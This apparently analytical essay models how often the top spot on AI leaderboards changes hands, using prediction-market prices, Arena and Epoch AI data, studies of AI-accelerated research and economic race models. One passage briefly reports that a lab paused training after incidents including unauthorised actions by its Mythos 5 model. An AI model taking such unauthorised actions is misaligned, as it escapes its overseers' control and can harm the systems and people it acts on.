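The simplest model of regaining the lead has two equally strong companies that swap places with probability *h* each month. Let *a* be the chance that the original leader is first this month. Next month it is first if it was ahead and stayed there, or if it was behind and the lead changed:

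next month's chance = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides shows that the distance from 1/2 shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*h* every month. The original leader starts at 100%, so after *n* months

P(first again on that date) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2*h*)^*n*

With *h* at 14%, the two probabilities separate quickly:

| Months ahead | First at every check until then | First on that date |
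|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 3 | 63% | 68% |
| 6 | 40% | 57% |
| 12 | 16% | 51% |
| 24 | 2.5% | 50% |

In this model, knowing who led at the start barely helps predict who will lead a year later. The original leader is in first place 51% of the time, usually after losing the lead and regaining it.

Traders' prices in mid-May 2026 imply a similar gap between the chance of leading on a given date and the chance of leading without a break until then. Kalshi's traders gave Anthropic, the incumbent, a 58% chance of being first on 31 December. Polymarket's traders gave Google a 77% chance of reaching first place at some point before year-end. If both prices were right, Anthropic had at most a 23% chance of keeping the lead without a break. The two-company model gives Anthropic a 54% chance of being first on 31 December and a 31% chance of being first at every month-end until then. Only $1,874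 had been traded on the Google contract, so the close match between the prices and the model may be partly luck, although Google did take first place around the start of October.

### The prices of 24 March 2026

In late March, Anthropic's lead looked very safe. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 models had stayed on top of the text leaderboard even though Google, OpenAI and xAI had added new models. The highest-ranked of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro, entered in third.

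The table compares Anthropic's prices on 24 March, which come from PredictMarketCap, with the two-company model and with a version for four equal companies. With *k* companies, each rival has the same chance of taking over when the leader falls, and the formula becomes

P(first again on that date) = 1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*) × (1 − *kh*/(*k* − 1))^*n*

| Check | Months ahead | Listed price | Normalised price | Two companies | Four companies |
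|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 0.2 | 97% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| 30 June | 3.2 | 57% | 49% | 67% | 63% |
| 31 December | 9.3 | 48% | 47% | 52% | 36% |

A 14% monthly chance of a change in leader implies almost exactly the 97% for March, when only a week remained, so that figure is not evidence of special confidence in Anthropic. A steady rate of turnover also produces a drop of about the same size as the fall from 97% to 48%, which PredictMarketCap took as a sign that the following six months would be "chaotic". Anthropic won every month-end market until September.

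Traders in March could not have known the 14% rate, because it includes results up to October. They had seen one change in six steps since August 2025, or 17%, so a forecast based on that record would have given the leader a slightly lower chance of staying ahead.

The June price was lower than either model predicts. Traders expected GPT-5.5 by then, so they had reason to think a change of leader was more likely than usual. After June the normalised price hardly fell. Traders seem to have thought that Anthropic had a little under a 50% chance of leading on any distant date, well above the 25% that an equal split among four companies would give.

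Anthropic could keep first place until the end of December only if it was first on 31 December, so its chance of an unbroken lead was at most 48%, even over nine months. If traders had expected it to stay first, all three prices would have been close to 97%.

Prices on other dates also fell as the deadline moved further away. For each of the following prices, the last column shows the monthly chance of a change that would produce it in the two-company model:

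| Date of price | Source | Incumbent | Check | Price | Implied monthly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2025 | Mousterou | Google | End of January | 83% | 18% |
| 26 December 2025 | The Deep View | Google | End of March | 74% | 10% |
| 26 December 2025 | The Deep View | Google | End of June | 65% | 9% |
| 12 January 2026 | Accrue | Google | End of March | 79% | 10% |
| 24 March 2026 | PredictMarketCap | Anthropic | End of June | 57% | 23% |
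| Late May 2026 | Struct | Anthropic | End of June | 76% | 22% |
| Mid-June 2026 | Polymarket | Anthropic | End of July | 84% | 11% |
| 29 July 2026 | Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* | Anthropic | End of December | About 74% | 7% |

The implied chances run from 7% to 23%, compared with 14% in the record. Traders seem to have expected roughly the right amount of turnover, but they were poor at telling which leads would last. They thought a change least likely in the winter of 2025–26, just before Google lost the lead, and in July 2026, about two months before Anthropic lost it. They thought a change most likely in the spring, in the middle of Anthropic's run of eight wins. Their poor timing could be a coincidence, since there are only eight prices and some come from markets with little trading.

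Traders came closest to treating a lead as durable in July, when they gave Anthropic a 74% chance of being first five months later. *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026*, an article on the gambling site OnlineCasinoReports, described them as "overwhelmingly" behind Anthropic, but the price still implied about a one-in-four chance that another company would be first.

### Turnover of models and of companies

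The value of *h* depends on what counts as leading. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes OpenAI as seemingly unstoppable until autumn 2025, then Google as the company to beat, and Anthropic as ahead by spring 2026, after it overtook OpenAI in revenue from businesses. By this account the leader changed twice in about half a year, while Polymarket's month-end winner changed only once.

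The research group Epoch AI has a longer record based on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

Epoch AI counts models, and a company's new model often overtakes its old one, so these figures overstate how much faster the lead changes between companies than on Arena. For example, OpenAI's o1 took the lead from its own o1-mini, which had held it for 96 days. OpenAI therefore led for 194 days in a row, about twice as long as o1-mini alone.

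The difference is even larger in the following year. OpenAI led on Epoch AI's scores from June 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. So one company can stay ahead for most of a year even if the median time a model leads is seven weeks. Over the same year, OpenAI won none of Polymarket's month-end markets with a known result.

OpenAI's lead was often very small, though. In June 2026 its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, and their intervals overlapped almost completely. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and notes that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. It also calculates past leads from current scores, which can differ from those available at the time.

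The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 may have been an exceptional model that rivals needed a year to match, or that competition may have become much fiercer since. We can't tell which from the lengths of past leads, because a lead as long as GPT-4's 352 days could also have happened by chance. If every lead had the same chance of ending each day and the median lead lasted seven weeks, a single lead would last that long only about 0.7% of the time, but at least one of 18 leads would do so about 12% of the time.

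### How the assumptions affect the estimate

A constant rate implies that every leader is equally likely to lose the lead at any time. But xAI's lead covered one month-end, Anthropic's covered eight, and Google's earlier one probably covered 11. If some leads are much more durable than others, very long leads will be more common than the model predicts, because a company that has led for a year probably has one of the durable ones.

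The rate of leader changes could also change over time. Future leads will be shorter than past ones if rivals release models more often, and longer if being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead.

The months are not independent either. A company that has just released a strong model is fairly unlikely to lose the lead until its rivals respond, so 14% is too high for the first few weeks. It may be too low later, when several rivals are about to release something. Because of this dependence, the true interval for *h* is probably wider than 2% to 43%.

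The 2.5% figure is an upper estimate of the chance of leading every day for two years, because month-end results miss some short leads. Counting changes of leader in Arena's past leaderboards would catch many of the missing ones.

Ignoring the size of the lead can bias a forecast in either direction. The model gives the incumbent an 86% chance of winning the next month whether it leads by one point or by 53, as Google did in June 2025. That is too high for a one-point lead and probably too low for a 53-point lead. A count of changes also can't show that a lead is growing. If one company's lead grew from 10 points to 100 over a year, the count would show only 12 months without a change.

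The two-company model assumes that the companies are equally strong. If one tends to produce better models, its chance of being first on a distant date is above 50%, whoever is ahead now. If the doubtful months are counted as wins for Google, it came first in 14 of the 23 months from December 2024 to October 2026, or 61%. For a date several years away, that share is a better starting point than the current ranking, though four changes of leader are too few for a reliable estimate.

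### What turnover can rule out

The record rules out very stable leadership during these two years. If the monthly chance of a change had been 1%, or an average lead of more than eight years, the chance of two or more changes in 14 steps would have been less than 1%.

It also gives little reason to treat first place today as strong evidence about who will lead in five years. In the two-company model, the current leader's chance of being first after 60 months is 50% if *h* is 14%, and only 56% even if *h* is 1.8%, the low end of the interval.

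These figures assume that the future will resemble the past, and turnover alone can't show that it will. Four leads have ended since December 2024: two of Google's, one of xAI's and one of Anthropic's. If each new lead had a 50% chance of being permanent, there would still be about a 6% chance of all four ending. With a 10% chance of permanence, that figure rises to 66%, so the record is compatible with a one-in-ten chance that the next company to take the lead will keep it for good.

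At the usual 5% significance level, ruling out a 10% chance that any given lead never ends would require 29 leads in a row to end. At the recent pace of four changes in 22 months, the remaining 25 would take more than 11 years.

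## Whether a leader could stop being overtaken

Rivals can overtake a leader when they are close behind it and can match its new models quickly. If either condition changed, a lead could last much longer than past leads have.

### How close the companies are

The leading companies' Arena scores are much closer together than they were in 2023. This table is based on scores with style control on from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. The last column applies Arena's formula.

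| Date | Gap | Points | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI over Google | 205 | 76% |
| Early 2025 | First over fourth | About 97 | 64% |
| March 2026 | Anthropic (first) over OpenAI (fourth) | 22 | 53% |
| March 2026 | Best US model over best Chinese model | 39 | 56% |
| March 2026 | Best closed model over best open-weight model | 49 | 57% |

A company can also recover from far behind. In March 2026 Meta's best model had 1,335 points, 168 fewer than Anthropic's, and Meta had made little progress for a year. By mid-November its Muse Wonder was third, 15 points behind the leader.

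But the gaps have not shrunk steadily. The best open-weight model was 174 points behind the best closed one in May 2023, 7 points behind in August 2024 and 49 points behind in March 2026. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came within 5 points of the best American model in February 2025, and a year later the gap was 39 points.

Epoch AI measures gaps in months, by how long ago the best model in the world had the score that a follower has now. It found that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and never less than four. Stanford HAI describes the same gap as effectively closed. The two can disagree because Arena's text leaderboard separates strong models poorly, so a model that is months behind can still win 44% of the votes.

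According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months, or 8 points, on the Capabilities Index since January 2026. It estimates that the top score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take more than six months, so progress in 2026 has probably been faster.

OpenAI and Anthropic were even closer, with OpenAI leading by 0.3 points in June 2026, or about a week of progress. The top score has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4, according to Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch AI's data.

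Other estimates of catch-up times are similar. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, reports that open models have taken between 2.2 and 9.8 months to match a closed one on the Artificial Analysis index, most recently 3.4 months. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that open models take half as long to catch up in each new generation as in the one before. That trend can't continue for long, because a follower needs some time just to train a model.

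These figures may make the followers look better than they are. Open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, and *How far behind are open models?* suggests that their developers partly train for the public tests.

Followers catch up mainly by copying. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one company makes an advance and others work out what it did and reproduce it. They can also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google has complained that someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it reasons.

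Copying seems to make up for a large shortage of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5 was the best open-weight model on Arena in March 2026, only 49 points behind Anthropic's best model.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Most of this evidence comes from years when people did nearly all AI research. If AI takes over that work, the company with the best model could use it to build the next one sooner, and its lead might grow.

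Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the share of the company's AI research and development (R&D) that AI performs. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and grouped them by type. Claude then investigated how much AI had contributed to each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the result. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

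The estimate depends on a company's own model grading its own work. It also measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May, Claude was already writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, but a model can write most of the code without deciding what the company should build.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the effect on speed. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

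*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But the estimate of 1.9 could range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and most of those benchmarks have clear right answers.

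Research also requires choosing good experiments, since each one uses expensive computing time. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill separately from coding. They had AI models propose experiments and interpret the results for eight research problems, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. They also had 24 human experts work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

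The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the same result in less than half the computing time. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without a similar acceleration. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods, and none of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half. The test did not include choosing which problems to work on, which is a large part of research.

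Jaffe and Sherburn also put their results into an economic model of when AI progress could sustain itself. Progress would sustain itself under most of the model's plausible assumptions in a company where AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people. If people still received a third of the research spending, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Anthropic was far from full automation in August.

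### Whether one company would keep the gains

For one company to become dominant, AI would have to speed up its research more than its rivals' research. TasteVal suggests that the gains are fairly general. In the results for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and other developers' models, skill at choosing experiments rose with the Capabilities Index, doubling with every 4.6 points since December 2025. A company that is *g* points ahead would therefore have an advantage in efficiency of about

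2^(*g*/4.6)

OpenAI's 0.3-point lead in June would have made its experiments about 5% more efficient than Anthropic's, which is too little to stop a rival from catching up. An 8-point lead, like the one closed models have over open ones, would make the leader's experiments about 3.3 times as efficient. So AI research is unlikely to turn a small lead into a permanent one quickly, but it could make a large lead much harder to close.

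METR's figures are some evidence that Anthropic was gaining more than others. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 instead of 1.9. But METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. And Google took first place on Arena from Anthropic while METR's staff were still working there.

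Anthropic seems to think that rivals could copy some of its gains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic's advantage came only from better models or more chips, it would have less reason to hide the details.

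Faster research could widen a lead even if every company benefits equally. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's current level four months later. The gap in points then depends on how fast both companies are improving:

| Pace of progress | Points per year | Gap after a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average since April 2024 | 15 | 5 points |
| Twice as fast | 30 | 10 points |
| Ten times as fast | 150 | 50 points |

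Globaia puts the entire rise from GPT-4 to the best model of 2026 at 52 points. If models improved at ten times the recent pace, a company with a four-month lead would be almost 52 points ahead.

The calculation assumes that AI speeds up discovery but not copying. If followers also copied ten times as fast, the delay would fall from four months to about 12 days, and the gap would stay at 5 points. Copying could become much faster, since the AI models in TasteVal were better at adapting known methods than at inventing new ones. But a follower can't copy a method that the leader keeps secret, or distill a model that the leader uses only internally.

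### What economic models of races predict

Economists have studied since the 1980s whether a leader has more reason to invest in the next invention than its challengers do. Gilbert and Newbery (1982), in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, treated the invention as a prize that goes to the highest bidder. Suppose the leader earns *M* if it gets the invention, and *L* if a rival gets it and earns *R*. The leader will bid up to *M* − *L* and the rival up to *R*, so the leader wins if

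*M* > *L* + *R*

If *M* is 100, *L* is 30 and *R* is 40, the leader will pay up to 70 and the rival will pay only up to 40. The leader usually wins in this model because competition lowers total profit.

Reinganum (1983) reached the opposite result in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*. In that model, spending more only raises the chance of succeeding soon, and the invention makes the old product obsolete. Suppose success is worth 100 to either company, while the leader's current position is worth 60 and the challenger's 20. The leader gains 40 by succeeding and the challenger gains 80, so the challenger spends more and is more likely to take over.

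*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) examines two companies that compete continuously. The gap between them tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined profits. If they earn 60 in total when level and 100 when one is far ahead, the leader has more to gain from extending its lead than the follower has from closing it. The leader then tries harder and tends to pull away, although other forces, such as the cost of effort, can reverse the result.

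A leader is most likely to pull away if the companies' combined profits are higher when one is far ahead and if extra spending reliably leads to progress. Challengers are more likely to overtake it if success depends heavily on luck and a new product replaces the old one.

The condition on profits probably holds in AI, because close competitors cut prices and a company without close rivals could charge more. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at a 50% discount, according to Artificial Analysis. Even without the discount, Carbon cost $7.76 per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with $10.04 for Claude Opus 5.5.

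The condition on spending is much weaker. Google had enormous resources and still delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because of disappointing results. Meta went from far behind to third place in eight months. In Gilbert and Newbery's model and in Reinganum's, the loser also can't copy the invention. AI developers can often copy one another within months, which makes a change of leader more likely.

AI-led research could make spending a more reliable way to achieve progress, because a company with twice as many chips could run twice as many AI researchers. This depends on their output being predictable, which so far seems more plausible for routine improvements than for new ideas, given the lack of inventions in TasteVal. The risk of lasting dominance is probably greatest if one company has more computing power, better AI researchers and methods that rivals can't observe.

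### When first place misses the real leader

Arena can rank only the models that companies submit to it, and a company's best model may be available only to its own staff. This also affects estimates of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a steady pace with a single jump. The acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are included.

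Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Arena lists a model at most two weeks before its general release, so if the pause continues, Anthropic may have to compete using older models even if it has a better one.

The effect on a ranking could be large. Suppose a company that used to release its models after a month starts holding them back for six months. If its models improve by 15 points a year, its public score would end up about 6 points lower than it would have been, although its research was just as fast. It could lose first place, and people who had bet on it would lose their money, while its real lead stayed the same or grew.

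A company that releases every model immediately can rank first with its best model while a more cautious rival holds back a stronger one. The leader may then be falling behind without any sign of it on the leaderboard.

Governments can also delay releases. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had to postpone the full launch of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers after American officials decided that its abilities were similar to those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic. A ranking made during such restrictions partly reflects which companies are allowed to release their models.

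Pausing *training* is different because it can reduce a company's real lead. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in 2026, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by its Mythos 5 model. OpenAI had paused its own training earlier, after a security breach.

Companies find it hard to slow down alone because each risks falling behind if the others continue, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This holds even though all of them might prefer a joint slowdown. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads, The Statesman reported in *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*. If a leader paused and was overtaken, that would therefore be poor evidence that technology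 alone had prevented it from dominating.

### Better contracts on dominance

Some people already bet on who will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as smart as a person. In December 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket traders gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI during 2026, according to The Information, while Google DeepMind was the favourite to develop it first in two Manifold markets. These bets don't test for lasting dominance either, because a company can announce AGI without having it, and a rival might match a genuine AGI a month later.

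A contract on the size of a lead could pay if one company's best model is at least 15 points ahead of every rival's on Epoch AI's index. Fifteen points is about a year's progress at the average pace since April 2024. The contract would have to specify which version of the index counts, since Epoch AI recalculates old scores. Arena's text board would be a poor choice because strong models score close together on it.

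A contract on the length of a lead could pay if the same company ranks first at every month-end for two years. The current leader has about a 2.5% chance of doing this under the model with a constant monthly chance of a change. A price of 15% would suggest that traders expected much less turnover than in the past. But the contract would pay even if the company's lead was tiny and rivals repeatedly came close to overtaking it.

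Catch-up time is a closer measure of dominance. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two ways to measure it. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability, which anyone with past scores can already calculate. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current ability, and traders could bet on that.

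Each time a model took the lead, an exchange could open a contract on whether another company would match its score within six months. If rivals normally caught up in four months and then began to miss the six-month deadline, that would be early evidence of a lasting lead. The test should use private questions so that followers can't match the leader's score by training for it. An independent group would also need access to unreleased models so that secrecy doesn't distort the result.

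Traders could also bet on whether one company will control more than half of the computing power that AI developers use. This would cover a possible cause of dominance that a leaderboard misses, though having the most computing power doesn't guarantee the best models. Each company's share would be hard to verify because companies keep many of the details private. They also often rent chips from one another, so the rules would have to say whether a rented chip counts toward its owner's share or its user's.

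### Why such contracts are hard to trade

Long contracts tie up money, and this can leave their prices very imprecise. Take a five-year contract on dominance that pays no interest, and a trader who thinks the chance is 10% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. By the formula for the cost of waiting, a Yes is worth at most

0.10 / (1 + 0.04 × 5) = 8.3 cents

and a No is worth at most 0.90 / 1.2 = 75 cents, the equivalent of selling a Yes at 25. If every trader agreed that the chance was 10%, the price could still sit anywhere between 8.3 and 25 cents without giving anyone a reason to trade. Paying interest on the money would narrow this range, but long-dated AI markets already suffer from thin trading.

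The payout may also be worth less in the very scenario that the contract is about. If one company became dominant enough to control much of the economy, money might buy less, or the exchange might no longer exist. Suppose a dollar in that world is worth *v* times as much to a trader as a dollar otherwise. Ignoring the wait, a trader who puts the chance of dominance at *p* breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

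*pv*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*

Solving for the price gives

*q* = *pv* / (*pv* + 1 − *p*)

If a trader thinks dominance has a 10% chance, and a dollar would be worth only a fifth as much to them in that outcome, they would pay about 2 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. The market price would then appear to imply a 2% chance of dominance, even though traders believed the chance was 10%.

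The price can also overstate the probability. Someone who expected to lose a job or a business if one company became dominant might value the payout more, as a kind of insurance. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to that person if that happened, the same 10% chance would justify paying 18 cents.

Six-month contracts on how long rivals take to catch up with the leader largely avoid both problems. Traders would get their money back soon enough to bet again, and the contracts would usually pay out before any company was powerful enough to make the money worthless.
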